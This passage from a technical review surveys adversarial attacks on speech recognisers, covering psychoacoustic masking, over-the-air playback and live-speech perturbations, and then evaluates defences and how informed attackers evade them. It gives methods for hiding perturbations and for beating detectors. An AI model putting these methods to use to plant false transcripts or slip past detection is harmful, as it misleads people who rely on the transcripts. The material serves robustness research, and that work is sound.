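A norm or a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much a recording changes, not how much of the change people hear. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, leaves it sounding the same, but the difference between the two waveforms has 39% of the tone's amplitude, which gives an SNR of only 8 dB. A whistle added during a pause in speech may be easy to hear even at an SNR of 40 dB, which it has if it lasts for a tenth of the recording at 3.2% of the speech's average amplitude.

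Norms fail to measure how audible a perturbation is because they don't depend on the order of its samples. Shuffling the samples would leave the norm unchanged but make the perturbation sound very different. Whether people can hear a sound depends on its frequency, when it occurs and what else they hear at that moment.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency impossible to hear. This effect, called frequency masking, lets an attacker hide a fairly strong perturbation near in frequency to even stronger components of the speech. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used it in an exact-sentence attack in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

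Their program first works out how much noise each part of the recording can hide. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 0.128 seconds and computes the energy at each frequency in decibels. It then shifts the scale so that the strongest component is at 96 dB. A sound file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it, so the program has to assume a level before it can compare the speech with the quietest sounds people can hear.

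In each window, the program looks for maskers, the frequency components that can hide others. A masker must be a peak in the spectrum, loud enough to hear in silence, and stronger than anything else close to it in frequency. The program computes a threshold around each masker that falls off on both sides. It combines these curves with the threshold of hearing in silence to get one value θ(k) for each frequency k in each window. According to this model of hearing, people can't hear a perturbation that stays below θ everywhere.

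The attack adds a penalty to the usual loss for the target sentence. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation on the same decibel scale, the penalty for one window is

average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Suppose the threshold is 60 dB next to a strong component of a vowel, and 20 dB at a frequency where the speech has little energy. A perturbation at 55 dB is inaudible next to the vowel's component, but exceeds the threshold by 35 dB at the other frequency. The attack can therefore use 100 times as much amplitude in one place as in the other. Making the perturbation quieter where it is already below the threshold has no benefit. The budget becomes a separate limit for each time and frequency, instead of one number for the whole recording.

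The search starts with an ordinary maximum-norm bound, because Qin and colleagues found it hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold. Once a small perturbation works, the search drops the bound and adds the penalty. It raises the penalty's weight while the model still outputs the target, and lowers it when the model doesn't.

They attacked Lingvo, a speech recogniser trained on LibriSpeech that decodes token by token, using 1,000 recordings and target sentences about as long as the originals. Every attack made Lingvo return the target sentence, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

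### Can people hear a masked perturbation?

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed control questions. Each person wore headphones, took one of three tests, and answered 20 questions about clips they could replay. The clips came from 100 of the recordings. For comparison, some clips contained perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack with the same target sentences.

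| Question | Unaltered recording | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which clip sounds more natural, the original or the altered one? (the original) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Is the clip identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Without the original for comparison, listeners reported noise in the masked clips about as often as in unaltered ones. The four-point difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could miss a small effect. When listeners could compare the two versions, they picked the original 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about a third of the comparisons. The perturbation is therefore sometimes audible, but few people would notice it without the original, which the target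 of an attack will rarely have.

These results come from a 2019 recogniser without large-scale pretraining, so we can't infer from them whether masking could hide the louder perturbations that Olivier and Raj needed for the multilingual versions of Whisper.

### Noise, altered delivery and a changed voice

Other attacks make changes that a listener can hear. Some add noise but keep the speech understandable, and others produce natural-sounding speech with a different delivery.

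T-SemAttack, which pushes several encoders' representations of the speech away from those of the original, leaves audible noise. It also uses a masking penalty, but the penalty's weight is fixed, so the perturbation can rise above the masking threshold when that helps the attack. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or street, where people routinely follow speech. They say they aim to keep the recording usable rather than make the perturbation imperceptible.

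Twenty volunteers compared altered versions of four sentences with the originals, on scales from 0 to 5. The table also includes E2E-VGuard, an earlier method that adds noise to protect recordings against voice cloning, and AudioShield, which changes the sound differently. The SNRs are averages for the larger collection that supplied the four sentences.

| Attack | SNR | Sound quality | Match with the words | Match with the voice |
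|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SemAttack | 17.6 dB | 3.01 | 4.32 | 3.87 |
| E2E-VGuard | 12.9 dB | 2.67 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| AudioShield | −2.4 dB | 2.63 | 3.32 | 1.66 |

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that treats quality ratings above 3 as acceptable. The 95% confidence interval for T-SemAttack's rating runs from 2.73 to 3.29, so their study can't establish that the attack meets this standard.

The last two rows show that SNR can be a poor guide to perceived quality. AudioShield's SNR is 15 dB lower than E2E-VGuard's, but listeners rated their quality almost the same. The quality rating is also a poor guide to intelligibility, because AudioShield scored much lower on word intelligibility.

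*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, which is designed to protect conversations against automated surveillance. Like the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, AudioShield adds its perturbation to an encoder's vectors and generates a new recording from them. Jin and colleagues therefore consider SNR unsuitable and rely on ratings of sound quality. In their tests, 49 listeners rated AudioShield 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for three earlier attacks that add noise to the recording. Another 36 people rated it 3.61 over a video call. Neither group transcribed what they heard. AudioShield's low voice rating in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that it makes the speaker sound like someone else, but that study was small and compared AudioShield with Zhang and colleagues' own attack.

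An AudioShield attack counts as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript are wrong, so it is untargeted. Some of the wrong transcripts are coherent by accident. For example, one recogniser transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time".

SMACK comes closest to natural speech with a different delivery. Yu and colleagues use a generative model to change a recording's intonation and timing, and search for changes that make the recogniser return a chosen phrase. The search needs only the recogniser's transcripts, not its gradients. With 500 recordings and five target phrases for each, it produced the exact phrase in 84.9% of cases on average across five recognisers. It succeeded more often when the target shared more speech sounds with the original.

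In a listening study of SMACK's recordings, 168 people wrote down the words they heard. Their word error rate (WER) was 4.68% for SMACK's recordings and 2.15% for the originals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average quality rating was 3.58 for SMACK's recordings and 3.77 for the originals. But the test included only four altered clips, and listeners also heard the original versions of altered clips, so some may have already known the words.

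The same listeners had a WER of 18.8% for recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's method, and rated their quality at only 1.89. This is hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' study, where a third of the answers about such recordings reported no noise. The perturbations in the SMACK study were probably louder, since the loudness that Carlini and Wagner's method reaches depends on how long the search runs. A listening study's ratings may therefore not apply to other recordings made with the same method.

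Counting words also misses changes in meaning caused by altered delivery, because people might write down every word correctly and still misunderstand the speaker. "The valve is open" becomes a question if the pitch rises at the end, and stressing a different word can change what a sentence implies.

### Does the listener have to notice nothing?

People can still understand a speaker in a noisy café or on a poor phone line. They can't tell from the noise which word the recogniser got wrong. Often nobody listens, because people read a transcript to avoid playing the recording. Zhang and colleagues add that even someone who notices the noise may be unable to replace the recording, for example if it is legal evidence.

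Researchers who measure robustness have a simpler reason not to require an inaudible perturbation. If people understand a recording but the recogniser returns a different statement, the recogniser has failed a task that people can do, whether or not they noticed the noise.

A false statement in a transcript deceives readers only while they trust the transcript. Strange noise in the recording gives them a reason to check it, and if they do, they will find the error. Noticeable noise matters less when the attacker only wants to destroy the meaning, since gibberish alerts the reader anyway. An attack that changes the meaning may therefore need to be better hidden than one that only spoils the transcript.

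Audible noise can also mask a word that changes the meaning of the sentence. If listeners understand 95% of the words but miss a short "not", they make the same mistake as the recogniser, so the attack doesn't reveal a weakness specific to the recogniser. An inaudible perturbation avoids this problem because listeners can still hear the "not".

The two objections support different requirements. An attacker who expects someone to listen has to hide the perturbation, but a robustness test only requires that people still understand the speech. Researchers testing robustness can therefore allow audible noise if listeners who don't know the sentence still write down the critical words correctly. The budget would then limit what people mishear instead of how loud the perturbation is. SMACK's listening study comes close to measuring this, but it gives an average over all words, not the error rate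 for the words that the attack replaced.

### Playing the recording in a room

An attacker who plays the recording through a loudspeaker can't control the exact waveform that reaches the recogniser. The microphone picks up the direct sound and then its echoes, while the equipment removes some frequencies and adds noise. The recogniser receives approximately

h ∗ (x + δ) + w

where h describes the echoes and w is the noise. The operation ∗, called convolution, adds delayed and weakened copies of the sound to each other. Delays can be very damaging to a finely tuned perturbation. Shifting T-SemAttack's perturbation in time, for instance, removed most of its effect on HuBERT. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, the success rate of their masked attack fell from 100% to 0%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack also failed every time.

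Attackers can prepare for this by searching for a perturbation that works on average across many rooms:

minimise the average over h and w of ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t)

where ℓ is the loss on the target sentence t. The researchers behind *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* did this for DeepSpeech with echoes measured in many places. They also limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz, where they found less distortion. They hid three phrases of two or three words in two pieces of music, and DeepSpeech returned the right phrase every time they played the recordings from half a metre away.

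However, the SNRs of these recordings were between 0.2 and 13.4 dB, so the perturbations had 21 to 98% of the music's amplitude. The researchers report that no one in their listening experiment heard the target phrases, although a phrase may be easier to hide in music than in speech. They tested only three phrases because each combination of music and phrase took more than 18 hours of playback.

Qin and colleagues measured the conflict between hiding a perturbation and making it survive playback, using full sentences. They used 100 speech recordings, and simulated 1,000 rooms to search for perturbations and another 100 to test them.

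| Recording | Correct or target sentence returned in simulated rooms | Listeners reporting noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31% | 6% |
| Prepared for many rooms | 63% | 100% |
| Prepared for many rooms, with masking | 50% | 83% |

Masking made the perturbation harder to hear but also made the attack less reliable, and most listeners still noticed noise. The final step of the search worked for only 81% of the recordings. If the 50% success rate covers only those, the rate for all recordings would be about 40%. Still, Lingvo returned the attackers' sentence more often than it correctly transcribed unaltered speech in the same rooms. Qin and colleagues did not get the same result with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

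Changes in delivery survive playback better than added noise does. When Yu and colleagues played SMACK's recordings to a phone, the attack succeeded 56.8% of the time at 50 cm and 30.4% at 2 m. The success rate of one noise-based attack fell from 23.6% to 4.7% over the same distances. The researchers explain that SMACK doesn't depend on fine details of the waveform, which echoes easily disturb. Part of the decline with distance isn't specific to the attack, because at 2 m the recognisers transcribed only 56.7% of ordinary recordings correctly.

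Jin and colleagues tested AudioShield on three voice assistants, with ten recordings for each assistant and distance. They played every recording three times and counted the best result. AudioShield spoiled the transcript in 24 of 30 cases at 10 cm and in 16 of 30 at 50 cm. Echoes and noise can help an untargeted attack because they also cause transcription errors, but an attack that aims for a chosen meaning can't use most of those errors.

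### Attacking live speech

In a live conversation, the attacker doesn't know what the speaker will say next. AudioShield avoids this problem by computing perturbations in advance that can be applied to any speech. Xie and colleagues instead try to predict the coming words.

Semantic Gambit, the attack that did more damage to wav2vec 2.0 than PGD, first takes in one to four seconds of speech. Meta's language model Llama 3 8B then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens to guide the network that generates the perturbation.

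At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the WER from 2% to over 35%, measured over whole recordings, including the parts it left unchanged. For recordings of 6 to 15 words, where the three-second perturbation covers a large part of the speech, the median WER was 93%.

But the result of over 35% assumes that the perturbation is ready as soon as the attacker stops listening. In practice, preparing it takes about 0.66 seconds, almost all of which is spent running the language model. With a delay of one second, the WER was between 11% and 19%, depending on how long the attacker had listened. The table compares attacks that use different information, averaging their WERs over the four listening times.

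| Information available to the attack | No delay | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sound and words, predicted next words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Earlier sound and words, actual next words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Earlier sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| None (the same perturbation for every recording) | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |

The language model helped a great deal when there was no delay, but with a realistic delay it raised the WER by only two or three percentage points compared with sound alone. A fixed perturbation, which needs no listening, did about two-thirds as much damage as the full attack.

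It is also unclear whether the attack works by anticipating words. If it did, the actual words should help at least as much as predicted words, but without a delay the actual words helped much less. Xie and colleagues conclude that the network benefits from having text, even if the text doesn't match what the speaker says. They trained the networks with a single random seed, so chance differences between training runs may also have affected the comparison.

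The perturbations hardly worked on Whisper small, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% it had on unaltered speech. The experiments used digital files and involved no human listeners. A real attacker would usually have to play the perturbation in the room while the person speaks. Playback would degrade the perturbation, and the speaker might hear it.

Despite its name, Semantic Gambit is an untargeted attack, so it isn't designed to produce a particular meaning. To insert "not" into a live sentence, an attacker would have to know when the verb is coming and add the word at that moment, so a plausible guess about the rest of the sentence might not be enough. An attack that imposes a complete sentence is easier to prepare. Ziv and colleagues computed fixed perturbations that made Qwen2-Audio return a chosen command whatever the speaker said, but they tested them only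 on digital recordings.

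## Which defences raise the perturbation an attack needs?

In the most favourable tests, defences forced attackers to make the perturbation about ten times as large. These defences added random noise to every recording or trained the recogniser on attacked speech, and both methods made it less accurate on ordinary speech. Some newer defences barely reduce accuracy, but they either offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them or have not been tested against one.

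Comparing defences requires measuring how much each one reduces accuracy on unaltered speech, how much it increases the size of the perturbation an attack needs, and how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker can include the defence in the search for a perturbation. For example, if a recogniser filters every recording first, the attacker can compute gradients through the filter and the network together to look for a perturbation that still works after filtering.

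### Adding noise to every recording

Randomised smoothing was developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. Instead of classifying x directly, a smoothed classifier returns the category k with the highest probability

P(f(x + η) = k)

where η is random noise with standard deviation σ in every sample. A computer estimates these probabilities by classifying many noisy copies and counting the votes. If σ is large compared with ‖δ‖₂, the noisy copies of x and x + δ are so similar that the vote nearly always has the same result.

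There is a proof of this. If the winning category has a probability p above 50%, it stays the winner for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The factor Φ⁻¹(p) comes from the normal distribution. It is 0 for p = 50% and 2.33 for p = 99%. R is a proven lower limit on the perturbation an attack needs, whereas a successful attack gives only an upper limit.

Voting is harder with sentences because a recogniser can return an enormous number of them. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with noise 15 dB below the speech. They therefore voted on words, using ROVER, a program that aligns the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. Suppose three noisy copies of "do not open the valve" give "do not open a valve",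 "do now open the valve" and "you not open the valve". A vote on whole sentences would have no winner, but the word vote returns the correct sentence because each error appears in only one transcript.

They tested this on DeepSpeech2 with σ = 0.02, which puts the noise about 7 to 11 dB below the speech in most recordings. The word error rate (WER) was 63% for a single noisy copy, 69% for a sentence vote over 100 copies and 50% for a word vote over 16. Fine-tuning the recogniser on noisy speech lowered the word vote's WER to 12%, and putting a noise filter in front of the recogniser instead lowered it to 26%, compared with 9.7% for the undefended recogniser on clean speech.

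### What the guarantee covers for sentences

Olivier and Raj also adapt the proof. They choose a sentence s and a limit k, and treat a transcript as correct if its WER against s is below k. If the transcript of a noisy copy is correct with probability p, then for every perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy copies still have correct transcripts.

This guarantee limits only word errors, so it can allow a change in meaning. With k = 25%, "do now open the valve" counts as close enough to "do not open the valve", because its WER is 20%. A limit of 20% or less would exclude every error in a five-word sentence, but fewer noisy copies would meet the condition, so R would shrink or the guarantee would no longer apply. Because s is the recogniser's own output, the guarantee can also protect a transcript that was already wrong.

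The protected range is small. With σ = 0.02 and p = 99%, R is 0.047. For a two-second recording with an average amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation of that size has about 0.5% of the speech's amplitude, which is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 46 dB. Most of the attacks on Whisper used louder perturbations. More noise would increase R for a given p, but it would also cause more transcription errors and so lower p. The guarantee is also no use against attacks such as SMACK, which changes the timing of the speech and therefore produces a large Euclidean distance from the original recording.

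Olivier and Raj did not calculate the guarantee for any recording, because a useful estimate of p takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence. The protection they measured is therefore unproven.

### How much louder exact-sentence attacks become

To test their defence, Olivier and Raj adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack. They averaged gradients over 16 noisy copies, since the random noise makes each gradient unreliable. For steps without a usable gradient, such as the noise filter, they computed the gradient as if the step left the recording unchanged. The table shows the results for DeepSpeech2 on 100 recordings.

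| Defence | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attack | Amplitude relative to the speech | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB | 4.5% | 0% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB | 16% | 3% |
| Noise of 0.01, fine-tuning | 11% | 14 dB | 20% | 8% |
| Noise of 0.01, filter | 17% | 10 dB | 32% | 4% |
| Noise of 0.02, fine-tuning | 14% | 8 dB | 40% | 6% |
| Noise of 0.02, filter | 31% | 5 dB | 56% | 6% |

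(Another table in the paper gives somewhat different WERs on clean speech for three of the smoothed versions, such as 36% instead of 31% for the last one.)

With noise of 0.02 and fine-tuning, the attack needed nine times the amplitude, and the WER on clean speech rose by six percentage points. The true increase in amplitude may be slightly larger, because the attacks on the defended models still got 4 to 8% of the target's words wrong.

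Most of the gain came from the noise and the fine-tuning, not the vote. Without the vote, an attack on the fine-tuned version with noise of 0.02 still needed a perturbation at 8 dB, but the WER on clean speech was 19% instead of 14%. Voting thus recovered some of the accuracy lost to the noise, but did not make the attack harder.

In this table, MP3 compression raises the perturbation an attack needs by 11 dB and the WER by only one percentage point. But it was less effective than the two fine-tuned smoothed versions against untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD). At 25 dB, PGD raised the WER to 79% with compression, about 60% with the smoothed versions, and 100% without a defence. The attack also had to approximate the gradient of the compression, and a better approximation might have found quieter perturbations.

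Even the smoothed models made many errors under quiet untargeted attacks. At 35 dB, the fine-tuned version with noise of 0.02 had a WER of 34%, compared with 63% for the undefended model. Its WER was only 29% when the attacker did not average gradients, so a test that ignored the defence would have slightly overstated the model's robustness.

### Smoothing on Whisper

Olivier and Raj later added noise to the recordings given to Whisper base. Whisper already tolerates random noise well, so it should lose less accuracy from this smoothing than DeepSpeech2.

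| Noise added | WER on clean speech | WER under PGD, 40 dB | WER under PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Noise of 0.02 reduced the WER under the 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but it nearly tripled the WER on clean speech. Noise of 0.03 gave a higher WER than 0.02 in every column. The attack added fewer errors at 0.03, but the extra errors from the noise outweighed that reduction.

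The defended model had a lower WER at 35 dB than the undefended one had at 40 dB, so an attacker would have to make the perturbation more than 5 dB louder to do the same damage, though the exact increase is unknown. Olivier and Raj do not say whether this attack averaged its gradients over the noise. If it didn't, an informed attacker could do more damage. They ran only untargeted attacks on the defended model, so the results don't show how much smoothing would raise the perturbation needed to produce a chosen sentence.

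### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training computes attacks during training and teaches the model to transcribe the attacked recordings correctly. If θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct transcript, the training minimises

the average over recordings of the maximum of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is an attack, so every training step requires a new search. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues reduced the computation in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* (2022) by fine-tuning a trained recogniser with searches of only seven steps. Their recogniser was a Conformer trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech.

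They also trained a denoiser, a network that reconstructs the original recording from an attacked one. They placed it before the recogniser and tested three versions: one without further training, one fine-tuned together with the recogniser, and one fine-tuned while the recogniser stayed frozen. Every defended version also added weak random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The attacker knew all parts of the defence and used 500 steps of PGD on 100 recordings to try to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence.

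| Defence | WER on clean speech | Bound 0.01: WER against the spoken words | Bound 0.01: WER against the target | Bound 0.1: WER against the spoken words | Bound 0.1: WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 98% | 41% | 101% | 16% |
| Denoiser, no fine-tuning | 4.6% | 94% | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 5.0% | 69% | 91% | 102% | 10% |
| Both fine-tuned | 5.2% | 62% | 98% | 96% | 49% |
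| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.7% | 25% | 100% | 83% | 93% |

The denoiser barely helped without fine-tuning, because the attacker could compute gradients through it. Fine-tuning it with the recogniser frozen worked best, and worsened results on clean speech by only about one percentage point. An attack with a bound of 0.01 got most of the target's words right on the undefended model, but even a bound of 0.1 got almost none right on the best defended model. With this search, an attack on the defended model would therefore need a bound more than ten times as large to get as many words right.

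The defence is better at stopping an attacker from producing a chosen sentence than at preserving what the speaker said. At a perturbation bound of 0.1, the best version transcribed almost none of the attacker's target sentence, but its word error rate against the spoken words was still 83%. The attack had probably destroyed the original meaning without substituting the target's.

Fine-tuning the recogniser alone helped only within a limited range of perturbation sizes. At a bound of 0.1, the fine-tuned model's transcripts were closer to the attack's target than the undefended model's, with a WER of 10% instead of 16%. The attacks used in training had bounds of at most 0.02.

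The number of PGD steps also made a large difference. At a bound of 0.01, the WER of the version with both parts fine-tuned rose from 12% after seven steps to 62% after 500. The best version's WER rose from 10% to 25%. Joshi and colleagues did not test the defence on a recogniser with large-scale pretraining.

### Varying the numerical precision

A recogniser can run in several number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits and round more coarsely. Pizarro and colleagues found that this rounding hardly affects ordinary transcripts but often disrupts an attack computed in another format. Their defence picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. It needs no training, and Whisper's WER on clean speech stayed at about 2%. The largest increase in WER was from 2.9% to 3.8%, on an encoder-decoder model trained in FP16.

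When Pizarro and colleagues attacked a version of Whisper in FP32, it returned the exact target for all 100 recordings in that format, but for only 28 in FP16 and 39 in BF16. When the format was random, about 56% of attacks succeeded. A model that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) returned the exact target in about 61% of cases, but its WER against the target was only 11%, so many of the failed attacks were probably off by just a word or two. Some may still have conveyed the attacker's meaning. Pizarro and colleagues compared the outputs only with the target, so it is unclear how often the defence restored what the speaker had said.

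An informed attacker can minimise the average loss over all three formats. Pizarro and colleagues ran this attack on three German CTC models with wav2vec 2.0 encoders, and it succeeded every time. The segmental SNR was 17 to 19 dB, compared with 19 to 20 dB for the ordinary attack on the same models. The defence raised the perturbation needed by only 1 to 2.4 dB, and part of that increase may be due to the shorter search, which ran for 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

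A detector can use the same idea by transcribing each recording in all three formats and raising an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. Pizarro and colleagues measured how often such a detector scored an attacked recording as more suspicious than an unaltered one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On the German models, the rate was 86 to 94% for ordinary attacks but only 47 to 48% for informed ones.

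Combining this detector with DistriBlock, a detector that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token, made evasion much harder. In the more demanding of two combinations, the informed attack still evaded detection, but its segmental SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. Its perturbation was 16 to 20 dB louder than the ordinary attack's, an increase similar to that from smoothing with noise of 0.02 on DeepSpeech2, and a listener would easily hear it. However, the attack had to satisfy several conditions at once in only 1,000 steps, so a longer search might find quieter perturbations.

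### A speech tokenizer trained against T-SemAttack

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect the speech tokenizer, which prepares sound for a language model, rather than the whole recogniser. Removing the noise beforehand had not been enough against their T-SemAttack. On VibeVoice-ASR, two standard denoisers reduced the word error rate from about 104% to 38% and 43%, and AudioPure, a diffusion-based method, reduced it to 22%. They did not adapt the attack to any of these defences.

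Their tokenizer, ROSETok, went through two stages of training. The first used about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. ROSETok had to reconstruct the clean recording and also match the vectors that Whisper's encoder gives for it, by minimising

1 − cos(E(x + η), W(x))

where E is ROSETok's encoder and W is Whisper's, which stays frozen. The second stage used 2,000 recordings altered with T-SemAttack and the same clean targets.

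Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vectors still conveyed the meaning by training a small language model to recognise the intent of spoken commands from the vectors for clean speech, and then giving it vectors for altered recordings. StableToken is an earlier tokenizer designed to withstand noise.

| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
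| ROSETok after the first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok after both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken lost almost none of its score under random noise but almost two-thirds of it under T-SemAttack. ROSETok kept most of its score but started four points lower on clean speech. ROSETok's second stage raised its score under attack by 15.5 points but lowered its score under random noise by 3.6.

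Zhang and colleagues do not report recomputing the attack against ROSETok. They computed T-SemAttack's perturbations on its usual surrogates, including HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, and had trained ROSETok on perturbations from the same attack. The score of 77.9 therefore measures ROSETok's resistance to a type of attack it was trained on, transferred from other models. An attacker with ROSETok's weights could directly push ROSETok's vectors away from those of the original speech, and the score might then be much lower. StableToken was not among the surrogates either, so its score of 35.0 may also overstate its robustness to a direct attack.

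Zhang and colleagues call their tests of denoisers and other filters "adaptive", but in those tests the defender adapts to the attack, not the reverse. They caution that ROSETok does not protect completely and that its robustness depends on the training data and the attacker's abilities. They tested it with one perturbation budget, so it is unknown how much larger a perturbation an attack would need against it.

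### Detecting transcripts that make no sense

A defender can also ignore the sound and check whether the transcript is plausible. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025) tested such a check against short bursts of noise that cause transcription errors in almost any recording. The attack uses a genetic algorithm to find a four-second pattern of bursts, then repeats it for the length of each recording. One possible target is maritime radio, where listeners already expect background noise.

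A small network trained to tell transcripts of altered recordings from transcripts of clean ones, using only the text, was right in 85.75% of cases. It found 77.25% of the transcripts from altered recordings, and 93.08% of those it flagged came from altered recordings. Some misses were probably unavoidable, because the noise did not always cause a transcription error.

These figures imply that half of the test transcripts came from altered recordings and that the network flagged about 6% of the clean ones. If only one recording in 100 were altered, about 12% of the network's alarms would be correct. The check doesn't change the transcripts, so its drawback for ordinary speech is the time people spend on false alarms.

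Reif and colleagues explain that the detector works because random errors rarely form real words. "Dune oat pen of all" consists of real words but makes no sense, so a check trained on suitable examples might catch it too. "Open the valve" is ordinary English, and only information beyond those words, such as an earlier sentence about a leak, could reveal that the speaker said "do not" first. Decoders that favour plausible text, like Whisper's, may also produce fewer suspicious errors after an untargeted attack.

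Reif and colleagues did not test the detector on fluent reversals or any other targeted attack, though other researchers may have tested similar checks. They argue that an attacker who knows about the detector could hardly evade it, because an untargeted attack gives no control over the errors. They did not test this argument, which does not apply to an attacker who chooses the output.

Pizarro and colleagues compare transcripts from several number formats, a check that does not depend on whether a transcript is plausible. If one format gives "do now open the valve" and the other two give "do not open the valve", the average WER between pairs of transcripts is 13%. For unaltered speech, the average for one of their CTC models was 0.17%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points, so this reversal would stand out. But an attacker who knows about the comparison can search for a perturbation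 that produces "now" in all three formats.
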